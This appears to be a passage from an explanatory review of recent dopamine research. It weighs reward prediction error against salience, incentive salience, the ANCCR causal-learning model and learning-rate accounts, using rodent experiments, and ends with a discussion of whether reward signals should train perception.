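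The odd sound produced a larger dopamine response than the standard sound (p = 0.011). The most important comparison was with the same sound in the control sequence, and that difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.089). The data therefore suggest but don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that dopamine responds specifically to the broken pattern.

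The direction of the response is also unclear. Iizuka and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest dopamine levels after each sound, because the sounds came too quickly for dopamine to settle. A deeper fall increases this measure as much as a higher peak does. The odd sound mainly produced a deeper fall, so the rats may just have found it more unpleasant. The researchers reply that a rare sound should then have been equally unpleasant in the control sequence, but that relies on the comparison that was not statistically significant.

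### Shocks that raise dopamine

Stronger evidence for an undirected signal comes from experiments with electric shocks. In papers from 2021 and 2022, Kutlu, Calipari and others argued that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core tracks novelty and signals how salient an animal perceives an event to be. The second paper linked this signal to latent inhibition, in which an animal is slow to learn about a cue it has often met without consequence.

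In *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*, Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested how novelty changes the dopamine response to shocks and the cues that predict them. Seven mice learned that a five-second tone ended in a shock. The next day, the researchers left out the shock on about a fifth of the trials. Dopamine in the accumbens core rose when the shock came, and it also rose, later and by less, when the shock was left out.

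Reward prediction error explains only one of these rises, the one that follows when an expected shock is left out, because the omission produces a positive error. When the shock comes, the error is zero if the mouse fully expected it and negative if it didn't, so dopamine shouldn't rise. Relief at the end of the half-second shock can't explain the rise seen when the shock comes either, because dopamine began rising soon after the shock started.

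Dopamine also stayed higher for longer when an expected shock was omitted than when it was delivered, which the researchers attribute to novelty. But an omitted shock is a relief as well as a surprise, so this result can't show whether novelty or relief caused the difference.

A second experiment added a light that predicted nothing. Ten mice spent two days learning that a tone predicted a shock. On the third day, the light came on with the tone in about a fifth of the trials, and the shock followed as usual. Five of the mice froze less when the light appeared, and in those mice the tone and light together produced more dopamine than the tone alone. In the other five, the light made no clear difference.

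Even the tone alone raised dopamine in the mice that the light had affected, whereas earlier studies had found that such tones lower it. Kutlu and colleagues conclude that novelty can reverse the direction of a dopamine response. The evidence for this is thin because they compared their results with earlier studies, not with mice that never saw the light. They also grouped the mice by their freezing in the same session. Mice that freeze less move more, so movement might explain some of the extra dopamine.

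Novelty could also affect the response to a later event. When mice received a long series of shocks 15 seconds apart, their dopamine response shrank. An unexpected light or tone then came between two shocks. The next shock produced more dopamine than the one before on the six trials in which a mouse visibly reacted to the light or tone, but not on three trials without a reaction. The samples are tiny, but the pattern fits the idea that salience depends on what the animal notices.

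These recordings can't show what the extra dopamine does. *Dopamine Response to Unexpected Aversive Outcomes Drives the Return of Extinguished Fear* (Patel, Tat and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice that had learned to fear a tone and then stopped freezing at it after hearing it repeatedly without a shock. A single unannounced shock brought the fear back. It also produced a dopamine peak in the accumbens core, in pooled data from all five recorded mice, and prevented the slow fall in dopamine seen the day before.

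In other mice, the researchers used light to raise or suppress dopamine release during that shock. Raising it made the fear return more strongly, and suppressing it weakened the return. The simplest reward account predicts that extra dopamine should have made the shock seem less bad. Patel and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which the loss of fear was impaired by boosting dopamine when an expected shock didn't come, although a relief signal should have helped. However, they cite other work in which the natural dopamine response to a missing shock promotes the loss of fear, so the causal evidence is mixed.

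### Shocks that lower dopamine

*Characterization of nucleus accumbens dopamine dynamics during positive and negative operant reinforcement* (Chow, Pilz and colleagues, July 2026) found the opposite response in the same part of the brain. The researchers trained rats to press one lever for food, another for 15 seconds with a companion, and a third to prevent or stop a mild shock. They recorded from the accumbens core in nine of the rats. Dopamine rose when the food or companion lever appeared. It fell when a tone warned of the shock, when the third lever appeared and when the shock began.

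This looks like a signed signal, because the same recording sites in the same rats distinguished good prospects from bad ones. The size of the response was a less reliable guide to value. In sessions with food alone, the food lever produced a larger response than the companion lever in its own sessions, which fits earlier evidence that rats prefer the food. When all three levers appeared in one session, the response to the food lever was about half as large and no longer differed from the response to the companion lever.

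The results are easier to compare side by side.

| Study | Animals and region | Event | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutlu and colleagues | Mice, accumbens core | Expected 1.0 mA shock | Rise |
| Kutlu and colleagues | Mice, accumbens core | Missing shock | Smaller, later rise |
| Patel and colleagues | Mice, accumbens core | Unannounced 1 mA shock | Rise |
| Chow and colleagues | Rats, accumbens core | Warning, then 0.18–0.26 mA shock | Fall at both |
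| Iizuka and colleagues | Rats, accumbens core and shell | Loud noise | Brief rise, larger fall, rebound at the end |

The recording site can't easily explain why the shocks had opposite effects, since all three shock studies recorded from the accumbens core. Differences between the core and the surrounding shell are also inconsistent across experiments. In the noise experiment, the early rise was stronger in the shell and the rebound in the core. Schultz cites a tail-pinch study that found nearly the reverse, with dopamine rising in the core during the pinch and in the shell after it ended.

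A separate threat signal in the tail of the striatum would let that region learn about danger while others learn about reward, but it can't explain a rise in dopamine in the accumbens core.

Shock strength is a better candidate explanation. The mice received about four to six times as much current as the rats, and Chow and colleagues mention intensity as a possible reason for the difference between their results and earlier ones. But none of these studies compared weak and strong shocks in the same animals. Iizuka and colleagues varied the loudness of their noise, and louder noise mainly deepened the fall in dopamine. If shocks work the same way, a stronger shock should not turn a fall into a rise.

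Chow and colleagues also suggest that it mattered that their rats had learned to work for rewards as well as to avoid shocks. But dopamine fell further in sessions with shocks alone than in sessions that also offered food and company. If the presence of rewards had caused the fall, it should have been larger in the mixed sessions. The comparison is imperfect because the mixed sessions always came second.

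In summarising earlier evidence, Chow and colleagues write that shock cues generally raise dopamine, while Kutlu and colleagues write that the cues lower it when presented alone. This may be partly because Chow and colleagues cite mostly experiments in which the animal could prevent the shock. A warning is less bad, and perhaps even good, if the animal can act on it. Chow's rats could also prevent the shock, but they stopped it after it had started about as often as they avoided it, so pain still often followed the warning.

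Differences in method may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Chow and colleagues averaged dopamine over the first half second after a lever appeared and the first second after a shock began, so a larger fall could have hidden an early burst lasting a tenth of a second. Kutlu and colleagues measured from the start of an event until the dopamine peak had returned to its starting level, which captures rises better than falls. The studies also used different species and different dopamine sensors. An experiment that varied the strength of the shock and the animal's control over it, while keeping everything else the same, would help resolve the disagreement.

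### Errors about cues with no value

Shocks matter to an animal, so any dopamine response to one could reflect its value. Kauê Costa and Geoffrey Schoenbaum, two of the researchers behind the 2026 rat study, had earlier avoided this problem by using sounds that predicted only other sounds. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, played rats two pairs of ten-second sounds. Sound A always came before B, and C always before D. The rats received no reward and didn't have to do anything.

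At first, all four sounds (A, B, C and D) produced similar peaks of dopamine in the accumbens core of 14 rats. The peaks shrank with repetition, as a novelty signal should. But the responses to B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding sound, shrank faster and further than the responses to A and C. The dorsomedial striatum showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Dopamine therefore reflected both how familiar a sound was and how well the rats could predict it.

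The researchers ran two further tests of what the rats had learned. In five rats, they reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The dopamine responses to B and D returned at once, although the rats had heard those sounds many times. In six other rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that A led to D and C led to B. Dopamine rose again, although each second sound still followed a familiar sound, because it was no longer the sound that had come before it in training.

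The swap matters because a reward prediction error could explain the other results if rats value new sounds a little. Suppose each sound is worth 0.2 for its novelty. Once a rat has learned that B follows A, it expects that 0.2 when it hears A, so B produces an error of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If B comes first, nothing predicts it and the error is 0.2 again. After the swap, the rat expects one sound worth 0.2 and hears a different one worth 0.2, so the error should still be 0, but dopamine rose.

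The swap is therefore the best evidence for an error about which event occurred, separate from its value, but it is also one of the less secure results. It came from only six rats, and the increase for the swapped sounds only just reached significance (p = 0.047). The rise was also slower than the others, so the researchers measured it between one and three seconds after the sound began.

Costa and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that the sounds had value. The responses to A and C shrank during training. If the rats had treated the sounds as small rewards, these responses should have grown, as responses to a food cue do. Earlier studies also found that animals won't work to hear cues trained this way.

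The same recording sites also carried reward prediction errors once food was involved. When B began to predict sugar pellets, the dopamine response moved from the pellets to B, much as it had moved from juice to light in Schultz's monkeys. This makes it harder to assign sensory errors and reward prediction errors to separate regions. Earlier research had found lasting sensory errors in the tail of the striatum, but no reward prediction errors there.

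A later test showed that the rats had used the first stage of training to build a predictive model. They went to the food port more often during A than during C, although neither sound had ever come directly before food. They must have combined the facts that A leads to B and that B leads to food. Among the six rats with normal brain function, those whose dopamine response to the predicted sounds had shrunk most in the first stage later showed this preference most clearly. This fits the idea that dopamine helps train the predictive model, though a correlation in six animals can't establish it.

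In this test, dopamine unexpectedly responded about equally to A and C in those rats, even though only A implied food. When the researchers silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region that supports this kind of inference, the response to A shrank and the preference for A disappeared. Costa and colleagues suggest that similar dopamine peaks can come from different computations. Fibre photometry, which averages over many nerve endings, may also have missed a real difference.

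An error about a neutral sound has no valence, but it could still have a sign. Dopamine might fall when an expected neutral sound doesn't come, as it does when expected juice doesn't come. These experiments changed the order and identity of the sounds but never left one out, so they don't show whether dopamine would fall.

### Separate errors for separate features

A 2024 model by Lee, Engelhard, Witten and Daw explains many puzzling dopamine responses while still treating them as reward prediction errors. In the model, different dopamine neurons carry errors for different features of a situation, such as a tone or the animal's position in a maze, whereas in the standard theory they all carry the same error.

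Suppose a tone adds 0.6 to the expected reward at the same moment as a dimming light subtracts 0.6. The total doesn't change, so a single error for the whole situation would be 0. But a neuron that handles the tone would fire a burst, and a neuron that handles the light would pause. A researcher who recorded only the first neuron might mistake its burst for a response to salience.

This is a useful warning about recordings from single neurons, but Costa and colleagues point out that models of this kind still depend on value. If neither A nor B has ever predicted a reward, both contribute 0 to the expected reward, so every feature-specific error should also be 0. The model could explain their results only if the sounds had acquired some value. Costa and colleagues favour a broader teaching signal, in which dopamine errors can concern several things, including value. They acknowledge that their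 findings also fit a broad definition of salience that includes unexpectedness, but argue that salience in this sense is itself a kind of prediction error.

### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Incentive salience, the pull of a reward or its cue, is a third interpretation, because it has a direction but need not teach the animal anything. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews the best-known evidence, which comes from differences between individual rats.

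In the usual experiment, a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds and a food pellet then drops into a dish. The rat doesn't have to touch the lever to get the food, but some rats approach, sniff and gnaw it. Researchers call these rats sign-trackers. Goal-trackers go to the dish and wait for the food, and a third group does both.

Sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn equally well that the lever predicts food, so a dopamine signal of prediction error for food should move from the pellet to the lever in both. It moves only in sign-trackers. In goal-trackers, dopamine continues to respond to the pellet and hardly responds to the lever. Blocking dopamine receptors prevents rats from becoming sign-trackers but leaves goal-tracking intact. Heck and colleagues conclude that dopamine makes the lever attractive but isn't needed to learn what the lever predicts.

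Research on mice that can't make dopamine supports a similar distinction. They starve with food around them unless they receive L-DOPA. They can still climb and cross wire grids, and if someone helps them eat, they prefer sugar to less tasty food. They seem to lack the motivation to approach food, although they can still enjoy it.

Supporters of reward prediction error reply that the two kinds of rat may rely on different learning systems. Sign-trackers would use dopamine errors to attach a stored value to the lever, which would make it attractive. Goal-trackers would rely on a predictive model, which they update with state prediction errors. This would explain why sign-trackers keep approaching the lever after the food has lost its appeal or stopped coming, while goal-trackers adjust more quickly. On this view, incentive salience describes the effects of an attraction that the lever acquires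 through reward prediction errors.

The reply is weaker if it assumes that dopamine serves only the first system. Costa and colleagues recorded dopamine signals for neutral sounds that look like state prediction errors. Such errors should belong to the second system. A rat may therefore use dopamine to update its model of events even when it doesn't use it to make a cue attractive.

Rats respond more strongly to a lever that brings food only some of the time than to one that always does. If a pellet is worth 1, a lever that brings it half the time has a learned value of only 0.5, so it should attract them less. One explanation is that unpredictable food keeps producing prediction errors, which keep dopamine high. The reward would then determine the direction of the attraction, and uncertainty would increase its strength. The increased attraction can persist after the lever has become reliable.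 Heck and colleagues see a parallel with casinos, where flashing lights and celebratory sounds accompany unpredictable wins and can become attractive enough to keep people gambling.

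## Dopamine as a signal of when and how fast to learn

Some researchers think dopamine controls learning without signaling an error about reward, and two such accounts appeared within a month of each other. In ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a dopamine burst marks an event as meaningful enough for the animal to search its memory for the cause. In a model by Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman, the burst sets how much an experience changes the animal's actions, while a separate error sets the direction of the change. In both accounts, dopamine is closer to the learning rate α in the earlier equations than to the reward prediction error δ.

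### Searching backwards from a reward

A temporal-difference learner estimates, at every moment, the reward still to come. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals instead look back from a reward to what preceded it. A mouse hears many sounds but finds few rewards, so checking what came before a drop of sugar water is easier than predicting what will follow every sound.

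The search relies on a memory trace that each cue leaves and that fades with time. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the equations for two running averages of that trace:

M(reward) ← M(reward) + α[E − M(reward)]

M(baseline) ← M(baseline) + α₀[E − M(baseline)]

E is the strength of the cue's trace at a given moment. The learner updates the average M(reward) only when a reward comes, and updates M(baseline) continuously. The difference M(reward) − M(baseline) shows whether the cue precedes reward more often than it would by chance.

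Suppose a tone sounds once a minute and juice follows three seconds later. If the trace starts at 1 and halves every three seconds, it is 0.5 whenever juice arrives, so the first average settles at 0.5. The trace averages about 0.07 over the whole minute, so the difference is about 0.43. If the tone were unrelated to the juice, both averages would settle at about 0.07 and the difference would be zero.

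The learner now knows how often the tone came before juice, but to act it needs to know how often juice will come after the tone. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 drops of juice, each just after a tone. The backward association, the probability that a tone came before a given drop, is 1. The forward prediction, the probability that juice follows a given tone, is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

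The learner uses these associations to compute a net contingency between the cue and the reward. Once this contingency crosses a threshold, the learner adds "tone causes juice" to a map of causes. It then learns the delay between the tone and the juice, which it must know before it can time its licking.

The tone is now meaningful itself, so the learner starts to search for its causes. The "adjusted" in the name refers to a correction for causes the learner already knows. If a light always comes before the tone, the signal at the tone shrinks once the learner learns that the light explains the tone. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine carries this adjusted quantity.

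In simulations, ANCCR reproduced most of the classic evidence for reward prediction errors, including blocking, unblocking, and responses to the size and probability of reward. The existing experiments therefore couldn't show which theory was right.

### Eleven tests against prediction error

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which the two theories made different, often opposite, predictions. They recorded dopamine in the mouse accumbens core, where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest.

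In the first test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average 12 seconds apart. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should be largest for the first drops and then shrink slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Under ANCCR the response should grow, because it depends on comparing two reward rates that both start near zero. It grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth didn't come from slowly discovering that sugar is good.

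In the second test, the researchers compared each response with the wait before it. A drop that comes sooner than average should produce a larger prediction error. Instead, the mice had larger responses after longer waits, and this pattern lasted for more than 800 drops.

Several later tests added tones that predicted the sugar water.

| Change in the task | Prediction error account | ANCCR | Result |
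|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from tone to reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| A second tone sounds before the first tone's reward arrives | Dip at the second tone | Smaller but positive response | Smaller but positive response |
| Rewards stop | Response to the tone disappears along with licking | Response outlasts licking | Response outlasted licking |
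| One cue predicts a second, which predicts reward | Response grows first at the second cue | Both responses grow together | Both grew together, then separated |

The first row follows from discounting. With γ = 0.9 per second, a reward worth 1 has a value of 0.73 three seconds before it arrives and 0.39 nine seconds before, so the response to the tone should nearly halve. In the second row, a standard temporal-difference model treats the new tone as the start of a new trial, which implies that the first reward was omitted.

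In the last test, mice learned that one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar water, while the researchers suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Under the prediction error account, this should have stopped the mice from learning and made their dopamine response to the first cue strongly negative. Instead, every mouse learned and developed a positive dopamine response to the first cue. ANCCR predicted this result, along with slower learning, because suppression at the second cue prevents the animal only from learning what caused that cue.

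These results are hard to reconcile with the standard version of temporal-difference learning. But its predictions depend on how a model divides time into states, and Jeong and colleagues concede that some unknown set of states might fit their data. They object that researchers can choose those states so freely that the theory is currently unfalsifiable.

### Dopamine as a learning rate for actions

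Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, doubted that a mouse in these experiments needs to learn values at all. Their nine thirsty mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they did. Over hundreds of trials, the mice collected the water faster because they prepared by licking during the delay and reacted more quickly when the water arrived. These two skills developed at different speeds, and changes in both on a given trial were related to how long the mouse had taken to collect the water on the previous trial.

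A mouse could improve this way by adjusting its policy directly. In the researchers' model, a simulated network controls licking and learns from a performance error, the gap between how quickly it collected the water and how well it expected to do. A separate unit that imitates dopamine sets the size of each update. When the researchers made this unit carry the performance error instead, the simulated mice ended up performing worse. They also did worse with a fixed learning rate. These results show that the arrangement works well in a model built around it, but not that the brain uses it.

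Recordings gave some support to the idea that dopamine sets the learning rate. Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials took longer to collect it at the end of training (r = 0.81). Their early responses did not predict how strongly dopamine would later respond to the tone, though they might have if dopamine were building up the tone's value. A higher learning rate could lead to slower collection because fast learning can settle on a mediocre policy. The model also produced a correlation between early dopamine and final performance.

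An artificial burst of dopamine can help test whether dopamine acts as an error signal or a learning rate. Suppose a mouse does worse than expected, with a performance error of −0.4 and a learning rate of 0.2. Without the burst, its tendency to behave that way changes by 0.2 × −0.4 = −0.08. If the burst adds 0.5 to the error, the change becomes 0.2 × 0.1 = +0.02, and the mouse learns to repeat the mistake. If the burst doubles the learning rate, the change becomes 0.4 × −0.4 = −0.16, and the mouse corrects the mistake faster.

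Coddington and colleagues calibrated their stimulation to natural dopamine responses and triggered it according to what the mouse was doing. The learning-rate model had predicted several of the stimulation's effects on learning, which didn't fit value learning.

The learning-rate account has more trouble explaining why mice press a lever when the only result is dopamine stimulation. If the performance error is zero, multiplying it by a higher learning rate still gives zero. The weak self-stimulation seen at natural frequencies is easier to explain than the behavior of mice that kept pressing despite foot shocks. In those mice, stimulation must have done more than speed up learning.

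### Longer gaps, faster learning

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found a simple rule for the learning rate. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received sugar water. Trials were about 60 seconds apart for one group and about 600 seconds apart for another. Both groups trained for roughly an hour a day, so the first got 50 tone-reward pairings a day and the second got six.

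The mice with longer gaps between pairings needed about a tenth as many pairings before they began licking at the tone. The approximate training time is the number of pairings multiplied by the gap between them.

| Gap between trials | Average pairings before learning | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
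| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

As the interval between pairings increased from 30 to 600 seconds, the number of pairings mice needed to learn fell twentyfold, so total training time hardly changed. This proportionality did not hold at an interval of one hour, where mice needed fewer pairings than any other group but more than the 1.3 that exact proportionality would have required.

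If the learning rate is proportional to the interval I between rewards, it equals kI for some constant k. A training period of length T contains T/I rewards. The total learning is then roughly

kI × T/I = kT

and the interval cancels out. For example, let each pairing close 1% of the gap between expectation and reward when rewards come every minute, and 10% when they come every ten minutes. After an hour, the expectation has covered 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45% of the distance in the first case and 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% in the second. With a fixed rate of 1%, six pairings would have covered only 6%.

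Dopamine followed the same rule. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 36 pairings with 60-second gaps and 3.6 with 600-second gaps. In both groups, it appeared well before the licking did. The rule also held for punishment. When the interval between shocks was three times as long, mice learned to freeze at the warning cue in a third as many pairings.

Burke and colleagues tested several more ordinary reasons why longer gaps might speed up learning. Mice given six trials a day at 60-second gaps learned no faster per trial than mice given 50, so the effect wasn't due to the animals being fresher or thirstier. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards didn't help either. Extra tones without reward during the long gaps did not slow learning.

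Two free servings of chocolate milk in each long gap slowed learning a little, so that mice needed 12 pairings. They should have needed about 27 if they counted every reward equally. Mice seem to track the intervals for different rewards largely separately, with some confusion between sweet liquids.

When the gaps were 60 seconds but sugar water followed only half the tones, the average time between rewards doubled. The mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94, so they needed about the same number of tones despite getting half as many rewards. When only a tenth of the tones were rewarded, a dopamine response to the tone emerged after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed when the gaps were 600 seconds and every tone was rewarded. The time between rewards therefore mattered more than the time between cues.

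ANCCR predicts this rule because it uses Bayes' rule. The learner updates P(cue before reward) only at rewards, but it updates P(reward)/P(cue) all the time. It can combine them sensibly only if both cover the same period, so an average that receives a tenth as many samples has to give each one ten times the weight.

An ordinary temporal-difference model that assigned value to the gaps between rewards fitted the behaviour poorly. It scored 445.5 on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, against 347.2 for ANCCR. Making the model's learning rate proportional to the gap improved its score to 352.7, but it still needed more training time at longer gaps and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. Burke and colleagues call this change ad hoc, because nothing about updating at every moment implies that the learning rate should depend on the time between rewards.

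The interval rule is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors. It also doesn't show that dopamine sets the learning rate, because these experiments recorded dopamine without altering it.

*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* presents another theory that links timing to learning, in which learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when rewards will come. Mice in that work could earn rewards except during an 80-second tone, and their dopamine changed sharply when the tone started and stopped. Burke and colleagues argue that such information theories cannot explain why mice learned more from each reward when half the rewards were missing.

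### Extra rewards and erased memories

The sharpest dispute over ANCCR is about rewards that come without the usual cue. Suppose sugar water always follows a tone, and an experimenter starts giving extra drops between trials, a procedure called contingency degradation. The tone still predicts reward perfectly, but a smaller share of rewards now follows a tone. In one of the eleven tests, extra rewards made the dopamine response to the tone fall faster than stopping rewards altogether did.

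A temporal-difference model predicts no change if it covers only the time between tone and reward, but it can predict a fall if it also assigns value to the gap between trials. If the tone is worth 1 and the gap 0, the error at the tone is 1. If the extra drops raise the value of the gap to 0.6, the error falls to 0.4.

Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, reported a result that is harder to explain this way. They trained rats with two cues that predicted two different foods, then also gave one of the foods without a cue. The rats' approach weakened only for the cue that predicted that food. If the gap had a single value, the response to both cues should have weakened, so a temporal-difference model would also have to distinguish between the foods.

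Qian and colleagues argued in 2024 that a better test is to announce the extra rewards with a separate cue. Announced rewards reduce the share of rewards that follow the original cue as much as unannounced ones do, so ANCCR predicts a weaker response to that cue. A temporal-difference model with a suitable representation of the gap predicts little change, because the new cue accounts for the extra rewards. Qian and colleagues reported that unannounced rewards weakened the mice's licking and dopamine responses, but announced rewards did not.

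ANCCR's supporters reply that mice generalise between cues, so rewards after the second cue maintain the response to the first even while the memory linking the first cue to reward fades. If so, licking is a poor test of what the animal remembers. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested the memory by measuring how quickly mice relearned.

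In one experiment, mice first learned that sugar water followed each of two tones, A and B, half the time. One group then heard only A, without reward, until they stopped licking in response to it. A second group heard A without reward too, but these trials were mixed with trials in which sugar water still followed B. After B had also stopped being rewarded, rewards resumed for both tones.

The first group relearned A within a few trials, which suggests that the old memory had survived. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 40% of those mice never relearned. ANCCR attributes the difference to the backward association, the mouse's belief that A comes before rewards. In this model, the mouse revises that belief only when a reward arrives, so the belief survives when all rewards stop but weakens with each reward that comes without A.

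The second group had also been slower to stop licking at A, which fits the claim that rewards after B protected the response. This finding helps answer Qian and colleagues, but it doesn't show that generalisation explains the result in their own mice.

Supporters of prediction error have another explanation for why memories survive. An animal might infer that it has entered a new situation, in which A no longer brings reward, and keep the old memory for later. The test was a third group of mice that heard A alone for five daily sessions, like the first group, and received rewards after B only on later days. If the explanation were right, the mice should already have stored their memory of A safely by then. But they relearned A slowly, as if the later rewards had erased it.

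The researchers also suppressed dopamine for five seconds after each reward on B trials. These mice relearned A quickly, so the erasure seems to require dopamine at the reward. This result is the most direct evidence that dopamine controls when an animal revises its memory of causes. It comes from a preprint by the laboratory that proposed ANCCR, and other laboratories have not yet confirmed it.

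### What adjusted temporal-difference models can explain

*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a researcher whose group moved mice along virtual corridors, argues that ANCCR does not replace the classic model. It says that temporal-difference learning also looks backwards, because it uses an error at reward to correct the values of earlier states. The forward and backward descriptions of this process are mathematically equivalent. The larger difference is that a temporal-difference learner constantly estimates value, while ANCCR acts mainly when it meets an event already identified as significant.

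The essay also argues that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of temporal-difference learning, and that versions with suitable parameters or modifications can explain some of their data. This claim covers only part of the evidence, since the 2022 paper reported eleven tests and the results on memory and spacing came later.

ANCCR has its own difficulties. In the virtual-reality experiments, dopamine rose when value increased and fell when it decreased, as when a mouse jumped away from the reward. Jeong and colleagues said their model reproduced these experiments, but according to the essay, the output of their code didn't match the results.

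Missing rewards are another problem for ANCCR. Dopamine dips further when a reward with a 90% chance doesn't arrive than when a reward with a 10% chance doesn't. Prediction error explains this directly, but ANCCR needs additional assumptions, which the essay calls somewhat arbitrary.

Burke and colleagues have since found evidence from those dips that favours ANCCR. In mice rewarded half the time, a dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but dips at the missing reward emerged only after 107. In standard temporal-difference learning, the tone's learned value produces both the response to the tone and the dip at the missing reward, so the two should develop together. ANCCR allows the delay because a missing reward has no significance until the animal has learned that the tone causes reward. A temporal-difference model that learned timing separately might also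 fit these results, but not one in which the error moves gradually back through the trial.

### Where the reward went

In ANCCR, dopamine does not signal a reward prediction error, but the model still needs something like reward. A learner that searched for the cause of every event would have no reason to prefer sugar water to the hum of a fan. Jeong and colleagues therefore assume that some stimuli are meaningful from birth, and that others become meaningful by causing meaningful ones. In temporal-difference learning, value spreads from rewards to their cues in much the same way.

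Both rewards and punishments are meaningful in ANCCR, so a mouse should search for the cause of a shock as well as the cause of a drink. A signal that only started this search would train the predictive model, and another process would have to choose between approaching and avoiding.

The full theory also ties dopamine to the value of a reward. It predicts that the dopamine response to sugar water scales with the sugar water's incentive value. When the 2026 experiment pushed dopamine below its normal level at reward, the mice licked less at both tones, which Jeong and colleagues explain as a fall in the estimated size of the reward. In this version, dopamine both allows the memory to be revised and raises or lowers the animal's estimate of what the reward is worth.

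In the learning-rate account, the performance error determines the direction of each policy update, and dopamine determines only its size. The policy still learns from a score, because collecting water quickly counts as good and collecting it slowly counts as bad. A mouse that could control its own dopamine could change how much it learned from its successes and failures, but it would still need the performance error to distinguish them.

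### The debate in 2026

By 2026 the critics of prediction error partly agreed with one another. Burke and colleagues point out that dopamine adjusts the learning rate in ANCCR, the Coddington model and the salience model of Kutlu, Calipari and Nestor Schmajuk, although the models differ in what determines the adjustment. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* calls for more models that experiments could prove wrong.

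The 2025 experiment that Piquet and colleagues reviewed also supported the classic theory, and in June 2026 Mesa said the newly traced circuit strengthened a model that had come under scrutiny. Calipari doesn't think the original recordings were wrong, but she told The Transmitter that better tools have changed how researchers interpret them.

The disagreement is partly about what happens in the brain and partly about how to explain it. The Harvard team had found that the dopamine burst gradually moved backward in time. Jeong and colleagues looked for this shift in their mice, but saw the response at the cue grow without it.

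The two sides may also be describing different parts of one process. A brain could compute a signed error and still learn more from it when rewards are rare. That would fit both the circuit recordings and the spacing experiments, but temporal-difference theory does not yet explain why the learning rate should grow in proportion to the time between rewards.

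## Whether people and animals should learn equally from good and bad outcomes

Someone who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant can learn that the food there sometimes makes people ill, and also that going there was a mistake. The first is a belief about the world, and the second changes what the person will do next time. A learner that gives bad news too little weight in its beliefs will be too optimistic. If it gives bad outcomes less weight than good ones when choosing actions, it may do better or worse, depending on how common rewards are, whether it ever returns to an option it has rejected, and whether it can survive its mistakes.

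### Why reward should not train the eyes

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for keeping reward out of perception. If a trip to lion country ends in a mauling, a negative prediction error makes the traveller less likely to plan such trips, as it should. But seeing a lion is also worse than expected. If the same error trained the visual cortex, which works out what the eyes are looking at, it would weaken whatever activity had identified the lion. After enough sightings, the traveller would stop recognising lions and would eventually be killed by one.

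Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* The pleasure a student feels at getting top grades depends on how the brain reads the report card. If that pleasure also trained the brain's reading, the student would learn to see top grades on every card. Byrnes proposes that perception instead learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the errors, whether or not the input is welcome. These errors are also more informative than a reward, much as a teacher's advice to write shorter paragraphs is more informative than a grade alone.

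One reader objected that DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari games using only the score, and that its visual layers had learned well. Byrnes replied that the score came from the game, so the program couldn't raise it by misreading the screen. The program could also fall into a snake pit and start again, which an animal can't do.

Others objected that a visual system trained on total reward would still see lions, because being eaten is much worse than being frightened. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander answers with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow feels good, a red one feels bad, and nothing later punishes the investor for seeing the wrong colour. Yet the investor doesn't start seeing green arrows on red days. Alexander admits that this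 could instead be because any change that turned red arrows green might damage the rest of the investor's vision.

In the same discussion, a commenter who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments suggested that the brain "trains on magnitude and acts on sign". People remember both disasters and triumphs better than dull facts, so how much they learn from an outcome may depend on its size, while what they do about it depends on whether it was good or bad.

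When thirsty rats expect a drop of water after a certain number of licks, their primary visual cortex becomes active when the water is due. If the number of licks changes, the activity moves to the new time, unless a toxin blocks the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Acetylcholine neurons respond to punishment as well as reward, so Byrnes argues that acetylcholine sets the learning rate and that the visual cortex is only learning to predict a shift of attention, even though this looks like reward learning.

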